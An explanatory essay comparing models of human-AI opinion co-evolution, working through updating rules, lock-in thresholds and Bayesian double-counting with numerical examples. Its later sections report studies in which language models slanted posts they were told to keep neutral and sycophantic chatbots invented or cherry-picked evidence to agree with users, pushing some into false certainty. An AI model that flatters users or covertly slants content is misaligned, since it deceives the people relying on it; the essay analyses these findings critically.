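# How predictions about human-AI co-evolution depend on the assumed rule of human belief updating

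## What co-evolution models contain and what they predict

Human-AI co-evolution is the process in which people change their views in response to what an AI system tells them, and developers change the system by training it on what people say. A co-evolution model is a set of equations or a simulation that repeats this loop many times to find where people's views end up. Some models predict that everyone will end up with the same views, some that the population will get stuck on a false belief, and some that disagreement will last. Most of their methods come from opinion dynamics, the study of how individual beliefs and public opinion evolve. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is a long review of the field.

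Tipping is an everyday example. Thousands of people in one city ask the same chatbot how much to tip a food courier, and it answers fifteen per cent, the most common figure in its training text. Some people who used to give ten per cent now give fifteen, and they mention the figure in reviews, forum threads and later chats. The developer trains the next version on newly collected text of this kind, in which fifteen per cent is more common than before, partly because of the chatbot. The new version recommends fifteen per cent with fewer qualifications, and the cycle repeats. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same feedback loop in recommender systems, whose suggestions shape the interests that users bring to them later.

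### The parts of a model

A model of that story treats the AI system as a participant, the AI source, that states a position. The model has to specify what a view is, what the AI source says and to whom, how a person updates their view, how the AI learns from people, who listens to whom, and who joins or leaves the population.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, simulates 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant. A user's values are a list of sixty numbers, forty for broad societal values and twenty for matters local to her community. The assistant keeps an estimate of those numbers and, by default, closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and her current values at every step. Her values in turn move slightly towards the assistant's estimate, the average of her neighbours in a random network, and whatever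 values her surroundings reward, with a small random change added.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population that shares one AI. Each person starts with a noisy private estimate of an unknown quantity, then repeatedly averages the estimates of people she trusts with the AI's latest output. That output is a weighted average of the population's beliefs, blended with the AI's earlier output. Some groups' beliefs can get more weight because those groups write more online.

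A model's predictions depend partly on whether it assumes a personal AI or a shared one. A personal AI repeats a user's own past views to her, so the risk is delay. A shared AI repeats the crowd's view, and the risk is that some people's estimates count for too much. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) also models a single AI, but the people in it hear only from the AI and not from each other.

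| Part | Tomašev and colleagues | Acemoglu and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Sixty numbers for values | One factual estimate | One factual estimate, with a degree of confidence |
| AI source | One assistant per user | One AI for all | One AI for all |
| Updating rule | Averaging, plus a pull towards an "optimal" set of values | Averaging | Bayesian, with double counting |
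| How the AI learns | Tracks its own user | Weighted average of all beliefs | Combines all users' beliefs |
| Network | Random | Any connected network of trust | None between people |
| Who enters or leaves | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Main prediction | Strong influence from a slow-learning assistant delays adaptation | One consensus, which a fast-retraining AI cannot reliably improve | Above a threshold of mutual trust, convergence on a false value |

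The models assume a closed population, in which nobody dies, grows up or moves in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists ageing and death among the things that made past societies unstable, so the models leave out one of the ordinary ways a dominant view loses influence.

The updating rule is the part that modellers tend to choose for convenience. Take a woman who tips ten per cent and hears the chatbot recommend twenty. The main candidates for what she does next are these:

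- Averaging (the DeGroot model): she moves a fixed fraction of the way towards twenty.
- Anchored averaging (the Friedkin-Johnsen model): she does the same, but a permanent pull back to her original ten stops her short.
- Bounded confidence: she averages only if twenty lies within a set distance of her own figure, and otherwise ignores it.
- Repulsion: if the message is too distant, or she dislikes its source, she moves away from it and tips less than ten.
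- Identity-protective updating: she judges the advice by whether accepting it would threaten her standing in a group she values.
- Bayesian updating: she treats the advice as evidence and revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule, given what she believes about how the chatbot arrived at its figure.

A Bayesian can double-count her own view by treating the chatbot's answer as independent evidence when the chatbot learned from her.

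A single change of opinion often doesn't reveal which rule a person follows. Starnini and colleagues give the example of someone with a negative opinion who hears a less negative message and becomes more negative still. Repulsion could explain this, but so could what they call directional updating, in which any message on the negative side of neutral pushes the listener further to that side. A positive message would distinguish the two, because repulsion would make the listener more negative and directional updating would make them less so.

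Some predictions follow almost by definition from the updating rule. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, averaging beliefs on a connected network brings everyone to a consensus with or without the AI, though the AI affects which value they agree on.

### Outcomes and how to measure them

Retained diversity is the variance of views at the end divided by the variance at the start. Fragmentation is a lasting split into several clusters, and polarization means that groups have moved further apart. People often confuse fragmentation with polarization.

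Suppose that half a population starts at 0 and half at 10 on an eleven-point scale, and that after many conversations the halves are at 4 and 6. To count clusters, Starnini and colleagues describe the effective number of opinions, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the population holding each opinion. Three groups with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would give about 2.6, because smaller groups count for less. In the example the number is 2 both before and after, so fragmentation is unchanged. To measure distance, they use the standard deviation, scaled so that the widest possible split scores 1 and an even spread across the whole scale scores about 0.58. It falls from 1 to 0.2. The groups have moved closer together, the reverse of polarization, and retained diversity is only 4 per cent.

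A stable equilibrium is a state that the rules leave unchanged and that returns after a small disturbance. The definition doesn't depend on what people believe, so permanent disagreement can be a stable equilibrium, and under anchored averaging it usually is. Consensus under plain averaging is not a stable equilibrium, because if a few people's beliefs shift slightly, the group settles on a slightly different common value and stays there.

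Lock-in requires that one view dominate and that contrary evidence or argument no longer be able to dislodge it. Informational cascades are a standard example in economics of agreement that fails the second condition. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, defines a cascade as a situation in which a person who sees what others chose before her does best to copy them and disregard her own information. The next person then learns nothing from her choice, so a thousand identical choices may rest on the private information of the first few people. As a result, a little extra information can quickly reverse a mistaken cascade, as the experimental study *Fragility of information cascades* explains. Before the reversal, a snapshot would show near-zero diversity and look just like lock-in.

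So a measurement of lock-in has to test how the system responds to a disturbance. Qiu and colleagues treat loss of diversity as an early indicator, weaker than lock-in itself, which they say also requires people to find contrary evidence hard to take in. Tomašev and colleagues test the response by suddenly shifting the values that the environment rewards and counting the steps until average utility regains 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery takes longer when the assistant influences its user more strongly.

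Slow recovery may not deserve to be called lock-in. In one of the paper's runs, a strongly influenced population (strength 0.5) appears trapped after a large shock, while a weakly influenced one (0.1) recovers. But under the model's equations, a user always catches up eventually if the environment stays fixed, because the assistant's estimate follows her belief and its pull fades. With the paper's default learning rates, the strongly influenced users should still have a little over a third of the gap left when the run stops, 120 steps after the shock, compared with about 6 per cent for the others. A longer run would show them catching up.

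Other writers define lock-in by duration. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines it as a feature of the world staying stable for centuries or longer, and Finnveden and colleagues refer to millions of years. A model whose steps don't correspond to any unit of calendar time can test resistance to evidence but not duration.

### Facts and values

When a question has a factual answer, such as how long cooked rice keeps, a population can agree on a wrong answer, and a modeller can compute how wrong it is. Acemoglu and colleagues do this with the "learning gap", the distance between the final consensus and the average of everyone's original private estimates. That average is the benchmark for pooling all the available information. There is no such benchmark for a question like how much to tip a courier. Qiu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say a population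 may converge on false beliefs, such as geocentrism, where objective truth is possible, and on harmful ones, such as support for slavery, where it is not.

This distinction causes particular trouble for Bayesian models, because a Bayesian needs something to estimate. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, each person repeatedly measures an unknown number with random error, and Bayes' rule determines how much weight she should give her own measurements relative to the AI's report. Without that number, there would be no measurement error, a report would have no precision, and the final belief could not be false. A Bayesian model of values therefore has to replace the value with some fact, such as what most people think, what a person would endorse after long reflection, or which norms lead to some measurable result. Any of these can be worth studying, but the result is then about that fact rather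 than the value. Qiu and colleagues prove their theorem for a measurable quantity and extend it by analogy to the contested political opinions in their simulations and to their analysis of chat logs, which concentrates on morality, politics and religion.

Tomašev and colleagues model values from the start, and they posit an "optimal" set of values for each group at each moment. A user's utility falls as her values move away from that optimum. This makes adaptation measurable, but it also means that a dissenter in a society that rewards conformity is scored as maladapted. They disclaim any ethical prescription and grant that resisting a social process may sometimes be morally necessary. Still, their main finding, that stronger influence from the assistant lowers utility in a changing environment, is meaningful only relative to the optimum they posited.

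Averaging, anchored averaging, bounded confidence and repulsion do not require a correct answer, so these rules can be applied to values without modification. They predict the spread of values, the camps that form and the distances between positions, but not whether the final state is better than the first.

### An equilibrium with no individuals in it

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, predict that growing reliance on AI can tip society into a "low-diversity, suboptimal equilibrium". Their model follows three totals: human cognitive capacity H, the quality of the shared stock of data Q, and the capability of AI models M. A dial u, running from 0 to 1, sets how much thinking people hand over to AI. The totals change over time as follows:

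- rate of change of H = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H
- rate of change of Q = cH − dA + r_Q
- rate of change of M = eQ − fS + r_M

A = αuM represents AI-generated content, and S = βA represents the contamination it causes in training data. H rises when people think for themselves and falls when they delegate. Capable people improve the data, AI content degrades it, and good data improves the models. The r terms represent outside help, such as education, data curation and technical innovation.

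These equations don't represent people's beliefs or the messages they receive, so there is no updating rule to examine. They also have no variable for diversity, so retained diversity can't be computed. Wu and colleagues label states with low H and Q "low-diversity" because, they argue, people who delegate more write less varied text. They describe a loop from H to Q to M and back to H, but M does not appear in the equation for H. When u is held constant, human cognition therefore does not depend on what the AI does.

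For constant u, the model also lacks the tipping point that Wu and colleagues report, a critical value of u at which a good equilibrium loses its stability and a degenerate one takes over. The equations are then linear and have only one equilibrium, which is stable for every u above zero because the eigenvalues (the numbers that determine whether a disturbance grows or dies away) have negative real parts. As u rises, the equilibrium value of H declines smoothly. With a and b set to 1 and no outside help, it is (1 − u)/u, which is 9 at u = 0.1, 4 at 0.2, 1 at 0.5 and about 0.1 at 0.9. Q falls in a straight-line relation to H. Wu and colleagues locate their threshold where the gradient of the curve for Q changes most, but on this curve that is always at the smallest u considered, so a threshold in the middle of the range would have to come from the settings of the simulation. Their "enhancement"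 regime at low u is the early part of a long climb towards a distant equilibrium.

The effect of one of their recommendations, raising r_M (improving the models themselves), depends heavily on the form of the equations. Q stops changing only when M equals (cH + r_Q)/(dαu), which does not contain r_M. Extra innovation therefore leaves long-run capability unchanged and lowers data quality, because the more capable AI produces more content until the damage cancels the gain.

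The low equilibrium depends on assuming that people never cut back their reliance on AI however bad things get, and that AI content does the same harm per unit however good the AI becomes. Wu and colleagues fairly call the model minimal and conceptual and do not claim to have validated it, though their talk of a critical threshold suggests a stronger claim. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) also predicts a possible collapse, but its model includes human choice. People decide how much costly effort to put into learning, and that effort also adds a little to the community's common stock of knowledge. The stock can vanish when AI advice passes a threshold of accuracy and people's effort is sufficiently elastic, meaning that they cut it sharply enough in response. Researchers could measure how sharply people cut their effort.

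## One population and one AI under four updating rules

Five people disagree about how much of their town centre to close to cars. On a scale from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it), Ana's view is 0.1, Ben's 0.3, Chloe's 0.5, Dev's 0.7 and Eli's 0.9. In each round, an AI tells all five the current mean of their views, and each responds. They hear from nobody else, and nobody joins or leaves. The starting mean is 0.5 and the squared distances from it are 0.16, 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.16, so the starting variance is 0.4/5, or 0.080.

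In the formulas below, x(t) is a person's view after t rounds, x(0) is her original view, and m(t) is the mean that the AI states next.

- Averaging: x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.2 × (m(t) − x(t))
- Anchored averaging: x(t+1) = 0.8 × x(0) + 0.2 × m(t)
- Bounded confidence: the same as averaging if |m(t) − x(t)| is at most 0.25; otherwise x(t+1) = x(t)
- Repulsion: x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.2 × (1 − 4 × |m(t) − x(t)|) × (m(t) − x(t)), where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1

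Bounded confidence and repulsion both put the border 0.25 away from the AI here, but they differ in what happens beyond it. Bayesian updating is not one of the four rules because it needs more inputs than this example provides.

Averaging is the oldest of the four rules. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*, trace it to French, Harary and DeGroot. It predicts consensus, which real groups often fail to reach. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a community that splits into two camps. The other three rules are among the answers modellers have since proposed.

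### The first round by hand

Ana starts at 0.1, which is 0.4 below the AI's figure of 0.5. Under averaging, she moves up by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, to 0.18. Anchored averaging gives the same result, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Under bounded confidence, she ignores the AI because the gap of 0.4 exceeds the limit, so she stays at 0.1. Under repulsion, the term in brackets is 1 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.6, so she moves by 0.2 × (−0.6) × 0.4 = −0.048, away from the AI, to 0.052.

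Ben starts only 0.2 below the AI and moves to 0.34 under the first three rules. Under repulsion, the bracketed term is still positive, 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2, and he rises by only 0.008, to 0.308. Dev and Eli mirror Ben and Ana on the other side of the scale, and Chloe already agrees with the AI.

Averaging and anchored averaging first give different results in the second round. Under averaging, Ana moves from 0.18 to 0.244. Under anchored averaging, she computes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 again and gets the same 0.18, so her belief has stopped changing. Under repulsion, the formula now gives −0.019, which is below the scale's minimum and counts as 0.

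| Rule | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eli at the end | Final variance | Retained diversity | Effective number of opinions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 1 | Consensus |
| Anchored averaging | 0.18, 0.34, 0.5, 0.66, 0.82 | 0.051 | 64% | 5 | Partial diversity |
| Bounded confidence | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.064 | 80% | 2.3 | Fragmentation |
| Repulsion | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.100 | 125% | 2.3 | Polarization |

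The people and the AI are the same in every row, and the AI behaves as even-handedly as possible. The assumed updating rule alone determines whether the AI makes people's beliefs more alike or drives them apart.

How different the outcomes look also depends on the measure. The effective number of opinions, the cluster count that Starnini and colleagues describe, is the same for bounded confidence and repulsion, because in both cases three people agree and two stand alone. Only the variance shows that Ana and Eli have moved outwards under repulsion. The word "polarization" fits the last row only loosely, because a majority ends up in the middle. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) reserves "bi-polarization" for a population that splits into two factions whose disagreement grows towards the maximum.

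Different versions of the same rule can also give different predictions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), a paper on groups of language models that debate with each other, adds a stage to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. An agent first averages its current view with those of others, then mixes the result with its original view. With a step of 0.2 and a weight of 0.2 on her original view, Ana first moves to 0.164, which is a shorter move than before, but she eventually reaches 0.278. The final variance of the group is 0.025, about half the figure in the table.

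### One function from averaging to repulsion

Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, fit averaging and repulsion into one formula. They call it an influence-response function, meaning a function that gives the change in a person's opinion after she meets someone else's, without describing the psychology in between:

- new view = x + α × w × (message − x)
- w = 1 − γ × |message − x|

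The persuasiveness α is a property of the argument, while the weight w depends on the distance between the two views. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly influence falls with distance. At γ = 0, distance has no effect and the rule is plain averaging. Between 0 and 1, people still move towards every message, but they close a smaller fraction of the gap when it is larger. Above 1, the weight is zero at a distance of 1/γ and negative beyond it, so people move away from more distant messages. The repulsion rule in the test case is this function with α = 0.2 and γ = 4, so repulsion begins beyond a distance of 1/4. Keijzer and colleagues also estimated α and γ from an experiment with Dutch Facebook users.

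In the test case, the predictions change abruptly at two values of γ, 2.5 and 5. Below 2.5, the turning point is further out than Ana and Eli, and everyone converges on 0.5. Between 2.5 and 5, Ana and Eli go to the ends of the scale, and the final variance rises from 0 to 0.100. Above 5, the AI also repels Ben and Dev, only Chloe stays in the middle, and the variance is 0.200. A researcher who measured γ as 2.5 with a small margin of error would not know whether to forecast agreement or polarization.

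The same γ can also produce different outcomes depending on who talks to whom. The illustrative repulsion model of Flache and colleagues has γ = 2, so influence turns negative at a distance of 0.5. In their simulation, people with random starting opinions meet in pairs, extremists push moderates away, and everyone ends up in one of two opposed camps. With the same γ, the five people in the test case reach consensus because they respond only to the mean opinion, and nobody starts more than 0.4 away from it. An AI that states the average view therefore shields people from the encounters that drive polarization in the pairwise model. This benefit would disappear if the AI relayed individual opinions.

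The ends of the scale also matter under repulsion. Keijzer and colleagues cut opinions off at 0 and 1, partly to prevent runaway dynamics and partly because survey respondents can't choose anything beyond the last option. They assume that the underlying opinion may lie further out. Ana, at 0, might just want no streets closed, or she might also want a new car park. Without the cut-off, she would be at about −0.7 after five rounds and still accelerating. The final variance of 0.100 therefore depends partly on the limits of the survey scale.

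No value of γ produces bounded confidence, because the weight 1 − γ × distance goes negative after it reaches zero. Bounded confidence needs a cutoff beyond which the weight stays at zero. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (Chuang and Rogers, 2023) expresses this cutoff by multiplying the averaging term by a separate factor, which is 1 inside the limit and 0 outside.

The fragmentation depends mostly on the sharpness of that cutoff. Keijzer and colleagues consider a more gradual version in which the weight is 1 − distance^β, which shrinks as views diverge but stays positive for any distance below 1. In the test case, this version leads to consensus for every positive β, because even Ana always moves a little, but consensus can take a long time. With β = 0.1, she needs about thirty rounds to halve her distance from the AI, compared with about three under plain averaging,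 so a simulation stopped after ten rounds would appear to show fragmentation.

### When the AI's statement moves

The AI in the test case recomputes the mean every round, but the mean is 0.5 every time in all four runs, so a fixed output of 0.5 would have had the same effect. Under averaging and anchored averaging, the mean stays constant for any starting views, because the pulls on people above and below it cancel out. Under bounded confidence and repulsion, it stays constant because the example is symmetric, and a small change to the population makes a large difference.

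Suppose that Eli starts at 0.7 instead of 0.9 and that everyone follows bounded confidence with the same limit of 0.25. The mean is now 0.46, which is 0.36 away from Ana, so she ignores the AI while the other four follow it. The AI still includes Ana when it computes the mean, so the mean is always below the average of the other four, and they move towards her each round. After nine rounds the AI states 0.349, which is just within Ana's limit. She starts to follow it too, and all five settle at about 0.35. Lowering Eli's starting value by 0.2 has replaced fragmentation with consensus. The group ends up closer to Ana, the one person who wasn't listening at first, and well below the original mean of 0.46, where averaging would have left it.

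The AI may also have its own slant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked language models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the meaning of the human originals. The models slanted the posts anyway, for example towards gun control. The paper then adds this slant to an anchored-averaging model in which the AI pulls every message part of the way towards a point it treats as neutral. If everyone weights all messages equally, this model reduces to the test case with a slanted AI.

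If the AI shifts the mean of the original five 5 per cent of the way towards 1 before stating it, the first value it states is 0.525. Under averaging, everyone eventually ends up at 1, because each round's mean already contains the earlier slants, the AI adds another, and nothing pulls beliefs back. Under anchored averaging, the mean settles at 0.506, a shift that a survey would be unlikely to detect. Under both bounded confidence and repulsion, Ben, Chloe and Dev settle at 0.558, while Ana and Eli end up at 0.1 and 0.9 under bounded confidence and at 0 and 1 under repulsion. So a developer deciding whether a slant of 0.025 is tolerable would find that it has a negligible effect under anchored averaging but determines what everyone believes under averaging.

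Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that a network can amplify such a bias into a much larger shift in average opinion. In the test case, the amount of amplification depends on how stubborn people are. If they put a weight of 0.8 on their original view and 0.2 on the AI, the mean shifts by 0.005 in the first round and 0.006 in the end, so there is almost no amplification. If the weights are swapped, the mean shifts by 0.02 in the first round and 0.083 in the end, about four times as much.

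### Telling the rules apart

These runs don't show which of the four rules best describes people, and psychological theory doesn't narrow the choice much. Flache and colleagues point out that modellers have derived both similarity-biased influence (the family that includes bounded confidence) and repulsion from the same two theories, Heider's balance theory and Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Similarity-biased influence follows if people want to resemble those they like, and repulsion follows if they also want to differ from those they dislike. The right rule may also vary with the setting, since a model that accurately describes influence in face-to-face talk can fail for conversations by computer.

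Some observations would rule out candidate rules. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* states that under averaging and anchored averaging, no opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions. The same is true under bounded confidence. If Ana fell below 0.1 after hearing the AI say 0.5, and random error could not account for the drop, none of the three rules could describe how she updates. The test only works if the AI's position is within the range, because an AI that stated 0 would also lower Ana's opinion if she updated by averaging.

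Averaging and anchored averaging are harder to tell apart. After one message, each of the five people holds the same opinion under either rule, so an experiment that measures opinions once before and once after a single exposure can't distinguish the rules, however many participants it has. The results differ only when the same people hear the AI a second time. Under averaging, the population's diversity eventually vanishes, while under anchored averaging 64 per cent of it remains.

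## Mathematical results for Bayesian users

Unlike a person who averages, a Bayesian weighs a message by how she thinks it was produced. She can still become certain of something false, but in the models below this is common only when her assumptions about the AI are wrong.

A Bayesian needs a fact to estimate, so suppose that Ana and her four neighbours are now estimating how many cars drive through the town centre on an average day, instead of arguing about how much of it to close. Each of them counts cars once a week, with random error. Every week an AI collects their estimates and announces a combined one.

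### How certainty outgrows evidence

In the model of Qiu and colleagues, each person keeps two estimates. Her private estimate is the average of her own counts. Her aggregate belief combines that average with what the AI has told her, and she passes this belief on to the AI. Each estimate has a precision, which is 1 divided by its variance and measures how sure she is of it. If the variance of one count is 1, a precision of 10 means she is as sure as she would be after averaging ten independent counts.

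The trust matrix W lists who listens to whom. Each entry is the factor by which a listener multiplies the precision that a speaker claims: 0 means ignoring the speaker, 0.5 means halving the claimed precision, and 1 means taking it at face value. With one AI and N − 1 users who never talk to each other, only two numbers matter. The AI gives each user the weight λ1, and each user gives the AI the weight λ2. The precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up, so the rules are:

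- user's precision next round = number of her own counts by then + λ2 × AI's precision now
- AI's precision next round = (N − 1) × λ1 × user's precision now

Qiu and colleagues let the AI take measurements too, but that doesn't change the threshold. Putting the second rule into the first gives the feedback loop:

- user's precision in two rounds = number of her own counts by then + k × her precision now, where k = (N − 1)λ1λ2

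Her own counts add the same amount of evidence every week, while the loop multiplies whatever certainty already exists. If k is below 1, each pass through the loop returns less than the one before, so the returned amounts add up to a finite multiple and precision grows linearly. If k is above 1, each pass returns more than the one before, and precision grows exponentially. The threshold is therefore (N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1. In the theorem's terms, the spectral radius of W (its long-run growth factor per round) is the square root of k, and lock-in occurs when it exceeds 1.

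For the five neighbours, the rules give these figures:

| Week | Counts the group has made | Ana's precision, λ1 = 1, λ2 = 1 (k = 5) | λ1 = 1/5, λ2 = 1 (k = 1) | λ1 = 1/5, λ2 = 0.5 (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 30 | 76 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 40 | 388 | 20 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,950 | 30 | 16.1 |

With full trust, Ana has the confidence after ten weeks that 1,950 counts would justify, although the whole group has made only 50. At k = 1, her precision grows with the square of time, and after week 18 it exceeds what the group's real evidence supports. Her estimate still converges on the truth in that case, but she is too confident in it.

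Above the threshold, the estimate itself becomes inaccurate. An aggregate belief is an average weighted by precision, so each new count, with a weight of 1, is averaged with an AI report whose weight keeps multiplying. Every two weeks, the influence of a new count on the final belief falls by a factor of k. With k = 5, counts from the first two weeks make up 80 per cent of the weight in the neighbours' final belief. If those weeks fell in the school holidays, the group would settle on a figure that is too low, and years of further counting would not correct it.

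Above the threshold, the aggregate belief has probability zero of converging on the truth, but the theorem as printed mistakenly says this of the private estimate. The private estimate is an average of Ana's own independent counts, so by the law of large numbers it converges on the truth whatever the AI announces. The proof in Appendix B uses the correct quantity, defining the error as the aggregate belief minus the true value. The weights printed there for later measurements shrink much faster than the proof's own recursion implies, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

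In this theorem, a "false" belief is one that does not exactly equal the truth, and the theorem does not give the size of the error. With 100 users, k = 1.1 and an AI that has no measurements of its own, the final belief is about as accurate as an average of 4,200 independent counts. If one count is typically off by 65 cars, the group's permanent error is typically about one car. The users will be extremely overconfident in a figure that is nearly right. Lock-in can cause a large permanent error in this model when k is large, when the group is small, or when people's early errors are in the same direction, as in the school holidays. Qiu and colleagues rule out the last case by assuming independent errors.

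### What the users get wrong

None of this would happen if everyone counted each measurement once. The neighbours' precision would then follow the second column of the table, and all five would learn the truth faster than any of them could alone. In the model, both the users and the AI double count, because the AI also treats the users' beliefs as independent of what it told them earlier. Qiu and colleagues defend these assumptions on the grounds that users tend to see a language model as an objective third party, and that developers train on people's stated preferences as though the model had not influenced them.

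In a large group, people double-counting their own beliefs is only a small part of the mistake, although the paper describes the mistake that way. Suppose Ana and the others each learn to subtract their own contribution from the AI's report. The loop then runs through four people instead of five, and with full trust k falls from 5 to 4. With 100 users, k would fall only from 100 to 99. Most of the echo reaches Ana through Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eli, whose views already contain what the AI said two weeks ago.

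A correction on the AI's side works much better. If the AI combined only the users' own counts and left out everything they had learned from it, the loop would disappear even if the users stayed naive. At full trust, Ana's precision would grow by six a week against five real counts, so it would be modestly overstated, but the overstatement would not compound.

Scepticism among users gives only limited protection. If trust varies between people, k becomes the sum of λ1 × λ2 over all of them, so a trusting majority can keep the loop going for everyone. Someone who gives the AI a thousandth of the usual weight is still persuaded, but later. At k = 1.1, the AI's claimed precision rises by 10% every two rounds, which cancels a thousandfold discount in about 145 rounds.

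### How the threshold depends on the number of users

Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak. With 100 users and one AI, it holds when both trusts exceed 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Taken literally, the same formula means that a chatbot with 100 million users would meet the condition when both trusts exceed 0.0001.

That conclusion assumes that the AI's certainty adds up across users. If the AI instead averages its 100 users' beliefs and reports about as much certainty as a typical user, λ1 is 1/100 and k equals λ2. Lock-in then requires λ2 above 1 regardless of group size, so users would have to give the AI's report more weight than its stated certainty implies. Qiu and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, saying that people scale down their trust as a group grows and that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends.

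Statistics alone doesn't determine which scaling is right. An AI that has learned from 100 independent observers ought to be surer than any one of them, which supports adding. A language model that imitates the tone of its training text might express only the confidence of a typical writer, which supports averaging. A developer could measure this by training models on reports from ten, a hundred and a thousand people and checking whether the stated confidence rises. Without such a measurement, we can't use the theorem to tell whether any real chatbot is above the threshold. Qiu and colleagues don't estimate k from either their simulations with language models or the chat logs they analyse.

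For a personal assistant with a single user, k equals λ1λ2, so the loop amplifies only if the user or the assistant gives the other's claims more weight than taking them at face value would.

### A chatbot that agrees with its user

A single user can reach false certainty by another route if the chatbot chooses its evidence to please her. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a conversation about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Every round has four steps:

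1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so seven times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which favours the truth with probability 3/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
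4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot's only aim is to agree with the user. The user starts out 50 per cent sure of the falsehood, and the simulation records whether she becomes at least 99 per cent sure of it within 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of π from 0 to 1. They did this for naive users, who believe every report is impartial, and for informed users, who suspect sycophancy. They also tested a strictly factual chatbot, which can choose between its two pieces of evidence but cannot invent any.

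Each report shifts a naive user's odds by a factor of 1.5 toward either the falsehood or the truth, so the user reaches false certainty when reports for the falsehood outnumber reports for the truth by twelve. From these rules one can calculate the proportion of naive users who would ever reach false certainty if the conversation never ended. The results are upper bounds on the expected rates in the simulations, which stop at 100 rounds.

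| Chatbot | π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | 0.8% | 31% | 50% |
| Strictly factual | 0.8% | 6% | 15% |

The simulations agree at the top of the range, where Chandra and colleagues report that half of users became certain of the falsehood when a fully sycophantic chatbot could invent evidence. Its messages carry no information about the world, so the user is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. With both kinds of chatbot, the rate of false certainty among naive users was significantly above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1 upwards. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled users, but significantly less often than the sycophantic one, so agreeing with users does harm beyond that of false statements.

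The simulations count a user once she reaches 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood, whether or not she stays there. A user who is nearly certain of the falsehood voices it almost every round. If the chatbot may invent evidence, she then hears support for the truth in only 60 per cent of impartial rounds and in no sycophantic ones. When π, the probability that a round is sycophantic, exceeds 1/6, less than half of all reports support the truth. She will eventually return to the truth if π is below 1/6, but she may never do so if it is above. For the strictly factual chatbot the threshold is 5/12, because even in sycophantic rounds it has to report support for the truth when both pieces of evidence favour it. Chandra and colleagues quote an estimate by Fanous and colleagues that leading models in 2025 were sycophantic in 50 to 70 per cent of responses, which is above both thresholds. The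 comparison is loose, since real evidence doesn't come in pairs with a reliability of 3/5.

These users also behave differently as a population from those in the lock-in model. When each person has a private, sycophantic AI, they all start with the same belief but split into two camps, each certain that the other is wrong. Bayesian users who share one AI converge instead.

### Users who know about sycophancy

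The informed user doesn't know π. She starts by considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely and revises her estimate of π along with her belief about vaccines. When the chatbot is highly sycophantic, on average she learns this and discounts what it reports, and her belief about vaccines stays near 50 per cent.

Some informed users were still misled, though far fewer than naive users. With a chatbot that may invent evidence, the rate of false certainty was significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. At π of 0.6 and above, the rate declined because constant agreement is easy to spot. With the strictly factual chatbot, the rate kept rising with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. The factual chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that may invent evidence, whereas the opposite was true for naive users. Chandra and colleagues suggest that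 selective reporting of true evidence is harder to detect statistically than invented evidence.

Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often a user can become certain of a falsehood. Someone who starts at even odds, and whose assumptions about how her evidence arises are correct, will reach odds of 99 to 1 for a falsehood in at most one case out of 99. If chatbots vary in sycophancy as the informed user supposes, her assumptions are correct, and her rate of false certainty, averaged over all values of π, can't exceed about 1 per cent. The 31 and 50 per cent in the table come from users who are wrong about the source of their evidence. They are "ideal Bayesians", the term in the paper's title, only in the sense that they do the arithmetic perfectly.

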